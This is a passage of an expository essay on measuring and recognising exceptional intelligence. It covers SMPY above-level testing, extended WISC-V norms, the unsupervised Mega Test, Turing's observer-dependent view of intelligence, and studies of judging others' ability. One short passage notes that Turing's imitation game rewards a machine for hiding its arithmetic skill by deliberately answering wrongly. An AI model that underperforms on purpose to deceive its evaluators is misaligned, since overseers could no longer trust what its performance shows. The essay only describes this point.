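The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, used a better method with thousands of children. It mostly recruited children who had scored in the top few per cent on their schools' routine standardised tests (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). Many of them were close to the ceiling of those tests, so the researchers had them take the SAT, which is meant for students about to leave school. Psychologists call this *above-level testing*.

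A child who scored 500 out of 800 in mathematics before age 13 was in the top 1 in 200 for their age, and a child who scored 700 was in the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, say that if the researchers had waited to test these children until they were 17 or 18, essentially all of them would have scored near the top and looked much alike.

The differences the SAT revealed were related to what the children did later. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into quarters by combined SAT score. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was considerably more likely than the bottom quarter to have achievements such as a doctorate, a patent or a very high income. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population.

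Other studies followed people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. Kell (2013) tracked 320 SMPY participants for nearly three decades, and Makel (2016) repeated the study with 259 people whom Duke University had identified in the same way.

| Achievement | SMPY group | Duke group | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | under 2% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | 1% |
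| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% | not given |

This is the best evidence that a test can tell apart people who are all above the ceiling of an ordinary test, and that the differences between them matter outside the test. It does not show that ability alone produced their achievements. A high score at 12 could lead to faster courses and more ambitious schools, so the scores may have helped to bring about what they predicted. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough of this kind of help improves people's chances of an exceptional career. However, differences among people in the top 1 per cent remain when researchers compare those with similar levels of education from universities of similar standing, which makes it less likely that such help fully explains them.

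The two groups in the table are also less independent than they look. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists Lubinski and Benbow as co-authors of the Duke study, so the replication used new participants but involved some of the same researchers.

The predictions are much less certain for individuals. More than half of each top group did not earn a doctorate. In another study, researchers gave 563 participants the SAT and tests of spatial ability. By the age of 48, 160 of them had a patent or a publication in one of three broad areas. Their SAT scores at 13 accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in which kind of achievement they had, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18 per cent. That is impressive after 35 years, but a parent predicting one child's career would be wrong most of the time.

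The SAT is supervised and has a large supply of questions, which limits access to the answer key, though its security is not perfect. Gewertz (2018) reports in *Was the SAT Leaked?* that in August 2018 the College Board apparently reused a test it had given in Asia the previous autumn, after the questions and answers had reportedly been circulating online for weeks. SMPY's main groups took the SAT decades earlier, and a 12-year-old had much less reason to look for leaked answers than a student applying to college.

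Above-level testing gives children a test designed for older people, so the harder test and its norms already exist. Even so, some children in the top 1 in 10,000 scored so close to the SAT's maximum that it could not measure their full ability. For the most able adults, there is no older group whose test could be used.

Redvaldsen writes that students with the highest scores at 13 must logically be brighter than the most able ordinary college freshmen, but this does not follow from the scores. A 12-year-old and an 18-year-old who both score 700 have done equally well on the same questions. The 12-year-old is much further ahead of others the same age and may well overtake the 18-year-old later, but only later evidence can show that.

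### Extending the norms to 210

Pearson, which publishes the WISC-V, originally reported scores on several of its main scales only up to 160. In 2019 Raiford and colleagues published new tables that go up to 210. They extended the range by using differences that the original tables left out, without adding harder questions.

One part of the test, Similarities, has a maximum of 46 points. Under the original tables, a child who had just turned ten received the highest scaled score, 19, for 40 points, so the last six points added nothing. Under the new tables, the same child can score 24 by earning all 46 points. A child who has just turned six reaches 19 with 29 points, which leaves room for scaled scores up to 28. The extension therefore helps most with young children, who are in effect taking a test for older children, and adds little for teenagers.

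Raiford and colleagues checked the new scores using results from 108 highly gifted children with an average age of 9.6. Under the new tables, 43 per cent of them had a higher overall IQ. The average rose from 134.9 to 136.3 and the highest score from 156 to 162. The highest score on any of the narrower scales was 180. No child came near the tables' maximum of 210. On a normal curve, about one person in nine trillion would score that high, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

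Experts in gifted education confirmed that the children's scores were as they expected. This compares the test with professional opinion, so it cannot show whether a child who scores 162 will later achieve more than one who scores 156. Researchers would have to follow the children for decades, as SMPY did, to find out. The answer key is reasonably safe because a psychologist gives the test in person and the child cannot look anything up, although an adult could coach the child beforehand.

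### Tests with no time limit

In April 1985 the magazine *Omni* printed the Mega Test, which Ronald Hoeflin designed to identify people at the one-in-a-million level. It has 24 verbal analogies and 24 spatial and numerical problems. Readers could use reference books and a pocket calculator and take as long as they liked, although the instructions suggested no more than a month. By Redvaldsen's count, 3,258 people sent in answers. The average score was 15, 21 people got 40 or more, and the best got 45.

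The Mega Society argues that it needs tests like this because timed, supervised ones do not measure accurately at such a level. This criticism is fair, because a norm sample of 2,200 would almost never include anyone that rare. But the Mega Test needed norms too, and Hoeflin derived them from scores on other tests that readers reported to him by post. In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming* (1998), he explained that he had calculated the IQs for scores up to 39 from 222 reported SAT results and extrapolated the rest. He was inclined to move the one-in-a-million mark from 43 right answers to 46.

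Redvaldsen used another method, estimating that the average score of 15 corresponded to an IQ of 137 and assuming that the 1,566 readers who scored at least 15 were spread out as the normal curve predicts. He concluded that the official norms were 5 to 11 points too high at the scores he compared, but that the test does reach the one-in-a-million level, at 46, 47 or 48 right answers, although no *Omni* reader had scored that high.

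About one person in a hundred has an IQ of 137 or more on the scale Redvaldsen used. The 1,566 readers in his sample therefore correspond to a general population of about 150,000, which should contain 0.15 people at the one-in-a-million level. The Mega Test's sample has the same weakness as the WISC-V's, but higher up the scale. People who volunteer to spend a month on puzzles may include more exceptional minds than this estimate, but if so, the normal curve is the wrong one to fit to their scores. In a 1991 review of the test, Roger Carlson accused Hoeflin of "overinterpreting the weak data of a self-selected sample".

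Mega Test scores also agree poorly with other measures. Redvaldsen cites a correlation of 0.374 with the Stanford-Binet and only 0.137 with the Wechsler test for adults. Kevin Langdon, who wrote another very hard test, found an overall correlation of 0.36 with five earlier tests in *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*. Of 25 readers who reported a Wechsler score, the one with the highest score (164) got 15 Mega questions right, while the one who got the most questions right (33) had reported a Wechsler score of only 133.

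These figures probably make the Mega Test look worse than it is. Nearly everyone in the sample had high scores, and correlations shrink when scores vary little, much as height is a poor guide to skill among professional basketball players. Some of the reported scores may also be wrong or date from childhood. But the test may measure something else, since a person with no time limit can make up for slower reasoning with persistence and an interest in puzzles. Hoeflin, Langdon and Redvaldsen all compared its scores with other test scores, but none followed the test-takers to see whether those with 40 right answers went on to achieve more than those with 30.

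The answer key was much less secure than those of the supervised tests. In 1992 Cole reported that someone had solved one of the hardest problems, about three interpenetrating cubes, and posted the answer online without knowing where the problem came from. He estimated that a patient reader of internet forums could already have collected about ten answers to the harder questions. By Redvaldsen's norms, ten extra correct answers would raise a score from 35 to 45 and the corresponding IQ from 153 to 170.

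The society later stopped accepting the Mega and Titan tests for admission. According to Cole, half the answers were easily available by then. Wooten, in *A Letter from Glen Wooten*, suspected this was an exaggeration, but pointed out that nobody could ever have stopped a dishonest test-taker from using a computer.

Cole's board-game questions would make leaked answers useless, because each test-taker could get a game with different rules. An unsupervised test-taker could still get help, and the society would still need to know how hard the new questions were. Cole proposed estimating the difficulty of a whole family of questions at once, which would let volunteers try some games without revealing the others. But the society would need a million ordinary volunteers to expect one at the level it wants to identify.

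## The view that intelligence depends partly on the observer

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He meant that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. People who design mental tests, by contrast, assume that ability belongs to whoever takes the test and that any competent marker will arrive at the same score.

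Turing held that we feel little temptation to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, as with a clock, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, as with leaves blowing across a yard. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent, and the one who sees no intelligence in it may have worked out its rules.

The word "emotional" is confusing because Turing also dismissed some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional", such as an unwillingness to admit that humans could have intellectual rivals. *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014) separates the two uses. A purely emotional objection is irrational, whereas an emotional concept is one whose application depends partly on how observers react. Turing contrasted emotional ideas with mathematical ones. Whether a number is prime, for example, does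 not depend on anyone's reaction.

Another philosopher, Peter Millican, thinks Turing was only warning readers against prejudice. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, replies that Turing went on to propose an experiment in which the observer is supposed to imagine intelligence, which would be odd if he considered that reaction a mistake.

### The paper machine

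The experiment involves three people. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a *paper machine*, a set of written rules that a person follows with pencil and paper in place of a computer. C sits in a separate room and plays a game against either A or the paper machine, without knowing which. Turing expected that C might find it quite hard to tell. He said he had tried a rougher version, but gave no figures.

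Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, explains that C has to be a poor player because an expert would recognise the machine too easily. Speed could also give the machine away. Turing wanted B to be both a mathematician and a chess player so that B could work fairly fast. Turochamp, a set of chess rules that Turing and the economist David Champernowne designed in 1948, took about half an hour per move to work through.

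The experiment tests only whether C responds to the machine as he would to a person. He does not have to judge how strong his opponent is, and he might lose to both. Turing wrote that playing a paper machine gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive. B, who looks up every rule and does every sum, is unlikely to have that feeling about the same moves. In the BBC radio debate *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), Turing said that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey work".

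### Red things and thinking things

Philosophers today would call an emotional concept *response-dependent*. A concept is response-dependent if what falls under it depends on how a certain kind of observer responds in certain conditions. The usual example is colour:

x is red if and only if x looks red to normal observers in normal conditions.

According to the formula, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. A white shirt under a red lamp looks red but isn't, because the lighting is not normal. The formula is informative only if we can specify the observers and conditions without relying on which things are red. If "normal observers" just means people who see red things as red, the formula is true but empty.

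Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, finds the necessary details in Turing's later *imitation game*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, on any topic, and has to decide which is which. Proudfoot takes Turing's criterion to be that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator (one who is not an expert on machines) in this game. To appear intelligent, the computer must fool the interrogator at least as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman in a similar game.

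The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail. The words "in the actual world" deal with an old objection, which a commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) raised again. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible conversation, could do any of these tasks, although few people would call it intelligent. Proudfoot answers that nobody could build one. Max Newman made a similar point about chess in the BBC discussion. He said that the Manchester computer could find the best move by analysing every possible game, but that this would take thousands of millions of years.

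Many philosophers have read Turing as a behaviourist, who thought that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. Proudfoot objects that a behaviourist would have had no reason to include an interrogator, a human rival or any deception, and could simply have set the machine some tasks. This is a good argument about the design of the imitation game, but it doesn't show that thinking depends on anyone's response.

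### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but distinguishes two ways a concept can be response-dependent. On the *transparency model*, having a property is nothing more than producing the right response, so being red is nothing more than looking red to the right people. On the *reference-fixing model*, our responses only pick out what we are talking about. People first identified water as the clear, tasteless liquid that feels wet, and later discovered that it was H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical structure would not be water.

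Wheeler argues that Proudfoot is committed to the transparency model and that the other model fits Turing better. On his reading, an interrogator who takes a machine to be intelligent makes a provisional judgement. Whether the machine is intelligent ultimately depends on whether it has the underlying nature of intelligence, which Wheeler supposes to be some pattern of computation. If she later finds a look-up table inside, she can change her mind.

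One of Wheeler's arguments concerns Turing's view that people who know too much about machines are wrong to deny that a machine could think. On the transparency model, Wheeler says, such an expert is wrong only because she disagrees with the novice, which is hardly a satisfying explanation. If intelligence has an underlying nature, she can be wrong about that nature.

Wheeler also sees a threat of circularity. Judging that something is intelligent takes intelligence, so the transparency model seems to explain intelligence in terms of more intelligence. Explaining being red in terms of red sensations avoids this problem, because the sensations are not themselves red things.

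Proudfoot answers that if intelligence is an emotional concept, no pattern of computation can be enough for it by itself. In an early paper, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, she said that, if so, there is no observer-independent fact that something is intelligent. In later papers she stresses that the object's properties count too, and that a response-dependent judgement can still be objective.

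The dispute about what Turing meant rests on a few sentences and may never be settled. Wheeler's account of intelligence has the advantage of allowing that everyone could be wrong about whether something is intelligent. But it requires intelligent things to share an underlying nature, as all water is H₂O, and they may not. Jade turned out to be two different minerals that look alike, and human brains, chess programs and language models could have even less in common.

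### When a stronger mind looks mechanical

Suppose Priya writes a chess program that beats a club player. He feels that he has met a formidable intelligence. Priya doesn't feel this, knowing that the program searches through possible moves and adds up points for each position. Yet both expect the program to beat them, and they are right, because it is better at chess than either of them, whether or not they call it intelligent.

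Priya can explain the program in general terms, but she can't predict its moves, as Vingean uncertainty would lead us to expect. Turing said that machines often took him by surprise. His first condition for withholding the word "intelligent" requires an observer to both explain and predict, so strictly the program doesn't meet it. In practice, a rough explanation often seems to be enough for people to withhold the word. Proudfoot quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who reacted to Deep Blue by saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

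People assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and decide that it does not once a machine succeeds. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls this the *AI effect*. An observer who does this every time will never find a machine that seems more intelligent than he is, because he stops counting a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. Turing excluded experts from his imitation game partly because he thought they were biased against machines. The same paper notes that he also knew about the opposite error, of imagining intelligence in a machine that has little.

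Schopenhauer thought that a lesser mind cannot recognise a great one. Turing's view reverses this, because an observer who understands more may see less intelligence. A mind that could explain and predict everything we do might therefore see little reason to call us intelligent.

### When a stronger mind seems to have no plan

Turing's second condition can mislead an observer who is far less capable than the target. The club player watches ten moves from the middle of one of Omar's games, without knowing who is playing. Omar moves a rook one square to the left and moves it back three moves later. He is waiting for his opponent to weaken a pawn, but to the club player he seems indecisive. If the club player then learns that Omar won, and won the next nine games in the same way, he has good reason to think that there was a plan, even if he still can't say what it was.

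Behaviour seems intelligent to an observer only within a certain range. It looks mechanical if it is too simple for the observer and can look aimless if it is too deep. An observer who sees no results and relies on impression may mistake a much stronger mind for a confused one.

A strong mind may also have reasons to hide its strength. In a sample conversation in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. A computer that answered correctly at once would reveal that it was a machine, so the imitation game rewards a machine for hiding its superior arithmetic.

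For the same reason, passing the game is poor evidence of superiority. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* reports that GPT-4.5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, was strikingly successful at making people think it was human. By Proudfoot's criterion, its success could show that it thinks if it did at least as well as the men in the comparison game, but it would not show that the model was more capable than the people it fooled.

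### Degrees of intelligence

Turing wrote about the *extent* to which we regard something as intelligent, which suggests that intelligence comes in degrees, but Proudfoot's criterion sets only a threshold. This makes sense if "intelligent" in Turing's sense means capable of thought rather than clever, as *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) maintains, because a slow student and a brilliant one are then both intelligent.

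Proudfoot suggests allowing for degrees of intelligence by changing the human contestant, for example from a child to an adult. A machine that can pass for a six-year-old but not for a twelve-year-old would have a place on a rough scale. But the scale stops at the most capable person available, and an observer would need it to continue past that point.

A definition of intelligence that depends on the observer can still be numerical. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) defines an entity's intelligence as a number based on how long the entity survives in a given environment, according to a chosen observer's model. A pendulum gets a low score if the observer can imagine someone stopping it. An observer whose model included no way of interfering with the pendulum would have to give it a much higher score.

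We could also rewrite the colour formula as a comparison, so that one mind is more intelligent than another if it appears so to average observers. This fails for Ruth and Omar. Omar is a much stronger chess player, but an average observer who plays through their games will probably see no difference, so on the transparency model they would be equally intelligent at chess. Proudfoot avoids the problem because her criterion doesn't rank anyone. On Wheeler's model, there can be a difference that no observer has noticed.

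### Mistakes and measurement

An individual can be wrong on either account. Someone who dismisses a machine after one glance at its casing is like someone who judges a shirt's colour under a red lamp. The imitation game prevents this by hiding the machine. Proudfoot argues that it also controls for the habit of treating machines as people, since the interrogator questions both contestants without knowing which is the machine. Early contests based on the game suggest that interrogators were, if anything, too suspicious, and would rather mistake a person for a machine than be fooled by one. On the transparency model, however, average interrogators cannot be wrong when the game has gone as it should.

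Some critics conclude that an emotional concept has no place in science. Bernardo Gonçalves calls it "mathematically empty", arguing that an objective judgement should depend only on properties that an instrument can measure. Proudfoot replies that a judgement can also be objective if it is free from personal bias. Her reply defends the fairness of the game, but a fair judgement of whether a machine seems human still does not measure how capable it is.

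This view conflicts with measurement less than it seems to. If Priya shows the club player her program's code, he may stop calling it intelligent, but its rating will not fall, because the rating measures what the program achieves rather than how it seems to him. *Noosemia* (2025) similarly interprets Turing's test as a test of *apparent* intelligence. The view conflicts with measurement only if someone insists that a score captures everything people mean by "intelligence", and even Boring, who defined intelligence by the tests, did not claim that.

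Researchers also disagree about whether *agency*, the capacity to act towards goals, depends on the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the boundary around it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. Capability raises the same question. Max, who took every question to his friend Andrew, is a poor mathematician if we draw the boundary around him alone, and a superb one if we include Andrew.

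The objection is too broad, because it would also apply to speed, which depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking through a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour according to her seated neighbour and at 105 according to someone on the platform, and both have measured correctly. But anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other, whereas nobody has a rule for converting the club player's impression of the program into Priya's.

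## How well people judge the intelligence of others

Psychologists study how well people judge intelligence by asking observers to rate how intelligent others seem, then comparing the ratings with those people's test scores. If the psychologists also test the observers, they can find out whether an observer's own ability limits his judgement, as it would if only an equal could judge.

### Strangers on video

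*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, a news article by Hedrih (2026), describes a study that Christoph Heine and colleagues ran in Germany. In the study, 198 people watched one-minute videos of 50 strangers and rated each stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale. The strangers did tasks such as reading a weather report aloud, describing something they had recently enjoyed or explaining what "symmetry" means. Observers and strangers had all taken the same three tests of mental ability.

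More intelligent observers judged intelligence more accurately, as did those who were better at reading emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Empathy and openness made no difference. The effect of intelligence was small. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a discussion on a test company's forum, gives a correlation of about 0.21 between an observer's IQ and accuracy. With a correlation of that size, the more intelligent of two random observers will be more accurate about 57 per cent of the time.

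The better judges relied on how clearly the strangers pronounced their words, what they said and the vocabulary they used. Ability would help with the last two, because an observer who doesn't understand symmetry can't tell a good explanation of it from a vague one and has to go by how it sounds. But 72 per cent of the observers were university students, many of them studying psychology, and they may have known what to look for.

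*Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* (Driebe, Sidari and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that measured the accuracy of people's impressions of others' intelligence. In the first, 88 men took eight intelligence tests. The researchers then filmed them reading difficult newspaper headlines, miming a word and trying to make the experimenter laugh. Sixteen women watched the clips and rated each man's intelligence. In the second experiment, 763 psychology students went on three-minute speed dates, rated each other and took a vocabulary test.

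The last column of the table shows each correlation as a success rate, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The conversion assumes that ratings and scores are normally distributed.

| Judgement | Correlation with test results | How often it picks the more intelligent of two people |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, average of 16 women | 0.34 | 61% |
| Videos, one woman | 0.22 | 57% |
| Speed dates, average of each person's ratings | 0.12 | 54% |

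The speed daters judged intelligence less accurately than the women watching videos, even though the daters could ask questions. This may be partly because a 20-question vocabulary test measures intelligence less well than eight varied tests, and because each dater met only about three people.

One person's strong impression is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a woman rates a man's intelligence two standard deviations above the group's average. If the correlation between such ratings and measured intelligence is 0.22, he will on average be only 0.44 standard deviations above the group's average, or about 7 IQ points. There is about a one in three chance that he is below average.

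Some cues that make people seem intelligent have little to do with test scores. Driebe and colleagues cite an earlier study by Reynolds and Gifford, in which people who spoke fluently seemed more intelligent but did not score higher. In the video experiment, men who seemed funnier also seemed more intelligent, but there was no clear link between how funny they seemed and their test scores.

### Grading other students' grammar

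Kruger and Dunning argued in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999) that people who lack a skill often also lack the ability to judge it in themselves or others. They recalled Richard Nisbett's remark about their fellow psychologist Amos Tversky that the sooner you realised Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you had to be.

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 students at Cornell University a grammar test with 20 questions and asked them how well they thought they had done. Several weeks later, they invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student received five classmates' completed tests, whose scores had the same average and spread as the whole group's, and estimated how many answers each classmate had got right. The students then looked at their own tests again and rated themselves a second time.

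The top students' estimates correlated at 0.66 on average with their classmates' true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The top students were off by about 1.8 questions per test and the bottom students by about 3.5. So the bottom students could still tell better tests from worse ones to some extent.

| Self-rating | Before grading | After grading | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter: percentile on the test | 61 | 65 | 10 |
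| Bottom quarter: questions right | 12.9 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| Top quarter: percentile on the test | 70 | 80 | 89 |
| Top quarter: questions right | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.4 |

The average student in the class got 13.3 questions right, so most of the tests that the bottom students graded were probably better than their own. Yet after reading them, these students still thought they had done better than about 65 per cent of the class. They did not notice that most of their classmates were better at grammar than they were.

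The top students had underestimated their rank for a different reason. They knew roughly how many questions they had got right but assumed that their classmates had done about as well. The grading corrected that assumption.

The contrast between the groups is less sharp than it sounds. Both raised their estimates of their rank, the bottom students by about 5 points and the top students by about 10, although only the top students' rise was statistically significant. The groups were also small, and their tasks differed, because the bottom students mostly graded people better than themselves and the top students mostly graded people worse. The study doesn't show whether the bottom students would have been more accurate if they had graded tests worse than their own.

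### The statistical objection

This study is part of the evidence for the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the pattern in which people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. Critics argue that the pattern comes at least partly from how researchers analyse the scores.

In another of Kruger and Dunning's tests, on logic, the bottom quarter got 10 of 20 questions right on average and the top quarter got 17, but both groups estimated that they had got about 14 (Fortune, 2023). Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses 14. People who scored 10 will overestimate themselves by four questions, and people who scored 17 will underestimate themselves by three. The result looks just like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the weaker students know no less about their own performance than the stronger ones.

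Economics from the Top Down (2022) puts the objection more strongly. The usual chart in effect compares people's scores with the difference between their estimates and those same scores. The scores are on both sides of the comparison, so a correlation appears even if the estimates are random.

Luck has a similar effect. A student who usually gets 12 questions right might get 9 on a bad day and land in the bottom quarter, where her reasonable estimate of 12 looks like overconfidence. Collins, in *Grade inflation and the Dunning-Kruger effect*, reports a further objection from Krajc and Ortmann that Cornell selects its students and then gives so many of them top grades that they learn little about where they stand. If so, the students may misjudge themselves because of poor feedback rather than poor insight.

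These objections do not explain the grading result. Kruger and Dunning compared students' scores with how accurately they graded *other people's* tests, so the two measures do not share a score. Luck on the first test would have put some students in the wrong quarter, which would tend to make the difference between the groups look smaller. The objections do apply to the bottom students' self-ratings, such as their estimate that they were at the 61st percentile when they were at the 10th.

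In a later talk, Dunning argues that people often fail to recognise high competence or even genius around them. The grammar study is weak evidence for this broader claim, because its top students were good at a 20-question test rather than exceptional.

### Leaders who seem too clever

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 379 middle managers, mostly in multinational companies. They collected about eight sets of ratings of each manager's behaviour as a leader from subordinates, colleagues and bosses. They also gave managers a 12-minute intelligence test when there was time, and had complete data for 171 of them.

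The ratings rose with a manager's IQ up to about 120, then levelled off, and were clearly falling by 128. The managers' average IQ was about 111 and their scores roughly followed the normal curve, so only about ten of the 171 would have scored 128 or more. The evidence for the fall is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the rise.

Simonton had predicted a curve like this in 1985. In his model, people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation more intelligent than they are. People who are more intelligent than the leader are a source of criticism. The leader's influence depends on the share of the group who can follow, minus the share who are more intelligent:

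| Leader's intelligence, in standard deviations above the group's average | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 50% | −16 points |
| 1 | 34% | 16% | 18 points |
| 1.2 | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| 2 | 14% | 2% | 11 points |
| 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

The difference is greatest at about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the people these managers led had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected a peak at 124. They observed a peak at 120, a gap small enough for chance to explain.

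The raters were judging the managers' leadership, not their intelligence, so the fall in ratings does not necessarily show a failure to recognise intelligence. One subordinate might give a brilliant manager a low rating because he cannot follow her plans and thinks they are muddled. Another might know that she is the cleverest person in the building but rate her low because he finds her aloof. Only the first has failed to recognise her ability. She might also be worse at leading people, in which case both ratings would be fair.

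The study cannot separate these explanations, because it did not measure the raters' intelligence or test the limit of one standard deviation that Simonton's model assumes. Antonakis and colleagues warn that leaders who seem ineffective may be effective by objective measures. They cite Simonton's research on American presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, although the brightest presidents had won their elections by the narrowest margins. They also quote a psychologist's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", which, if true, means that voters may reject a candidate they recognise as abler.

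### When one right answer wins over a group

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10.

If one member of a group understands a problem like this, the group usually ends up adopting that member's answer, even if everyone else started out wrong. Psychologists call this pattern *truth wins*. Patrick Laughlin, who studied it for decades, found that it depends on whether the solver can demonstrate that the answer is correct. With a colleague named Ellis, he set out four conditions for this:

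1. The members agree on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve it.
3. The members who cannot solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes one.
4. The members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to explain the solution.

The third condition concerns how much the others must already understand. For the bat-and-ball problem, they need only add and subtract. If the ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, the total is $1.10 and the difference is $1. Someone who got the problem wrong can check this answer in a few seconds, because checking it is easier than finding it. Nobody can demonstrate the answer this way if the group has to choose the best painting in an exhibition.

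Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested how often a single argument changes people's answers. They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After each answer, the student read a short printed argument from an earlier participant, with no indication of how confident or able that person was. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched 45 per cent of the time. No student with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

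This is good evidence that people can recognise a better answer than their own. But the sound argument failed more than half the time, even though it required only simple arithmetic. It may persuade more people in a discussion, where the solver can reply to objections.

In conversation, people also respond to confidence. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident member was right in 24 pairs, all of which adopted that answer, and wrong in 12 pairs, seven of which adopted the wrong answer. In another experiment, people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

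Trouche and colleagues suspected that some of these unsure people had guessed right on multiple-choice questions, and so had no argument to offer. In their own group experiments, they checked people's explanations to make sure that those with the right answer had understood the problem. These people nearly always convinced their groups, even when someone else was more confident. Many of the people they convinced later solved new problems of the same kind alone, which suggests they had followed the argument and not just given in.

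People who see only the answer have much less evidence to judge by. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Groups also have more trouble recognising the correct answer when the available evidence doesn't settle the question. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), groups of four tried to work out a hidden rule. They rejected rules that didn't fit the evidence as well as the best of four people working separately, but they recognised the correct rule only as well as the second-best. If the examples so far are 2, 4 and 8, anyone can show that the rule isn't "odd numbers", but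 a member who correctly suspects "powers of 2" can't yet rule out "even numbers".

Outside feedback makes it easier to judge the intelligence of others. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) describes a code-breaking task in which each letter stood for a number, and people learned after every attempt whether their guess was correct. Groups of three to five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone.

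*Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (University of Kansas, 2022) describes research by Nate Meikle, who found that teams decide better when members can demonstrate and recognise correct proposals. Rank may also get in the way of the right answer at work. Meikle points out that people may want to please the boss more than they want to be right.

In all these experiments, people recognised a better *answer*. A student can accept that the ball costs 5 cents without concluding that whoever told her is more intelligent than she is. If the same person keeps correcting her, she has better evidence that they are more intelligent, but that evidence comes from their track record.

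### Judging people above oneself

Driebe and colleagues write that people can detect intelligence, meaning that people's ratings of others follow test scores better than chance. This is different from detecting that someone is more intelligent than oneself. An observer can judge a mixed group of people fairly accurately and still be very bad at judging those more intelligent than he is.

Suppose Leila and Viktor are equally intelligent, and each rates eight strangers' intelligence from 1 to 5. Strangers A to D are less intelligent than Leila and Viktor, and E to H are more intelligent. A is the least intelligent of the eight, and H is the most.

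| Observer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Viktor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.59 |

Leila recognises everyone more intelligent than she is but cannot rank them. Viktor sees nothing special in any of the four and ranks them all below D, who is less intelligent than he is. Yet his correlation of 0.59 is far higher than the 0.22 for individual women in the video experiment. Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether observers recognise people more intelligent than they are.

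It also leaves the main finding of Heine and colleagues open to two readings. Intelligence may help an observer to judge everyone, whether they are more or less intelligent than the observer. Or perhaps all observers judge less intelligent people well and more intelligent people badly, and the more intelligent observers do better because more of the strangers are less intelligent than they are. Only the second reading would support the view that an observer must be at least as intelligent as the person being judged.

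None of these studies reports separately how accurately observers judge people more able and less able than themselves. The grammar study comes closest, because the students in the bottom quarter were mostly judging people more able than themselves. The students in Paris were also doing this in a limited sense, since they had failed the problem and were reading an argument from someone who had solved it.

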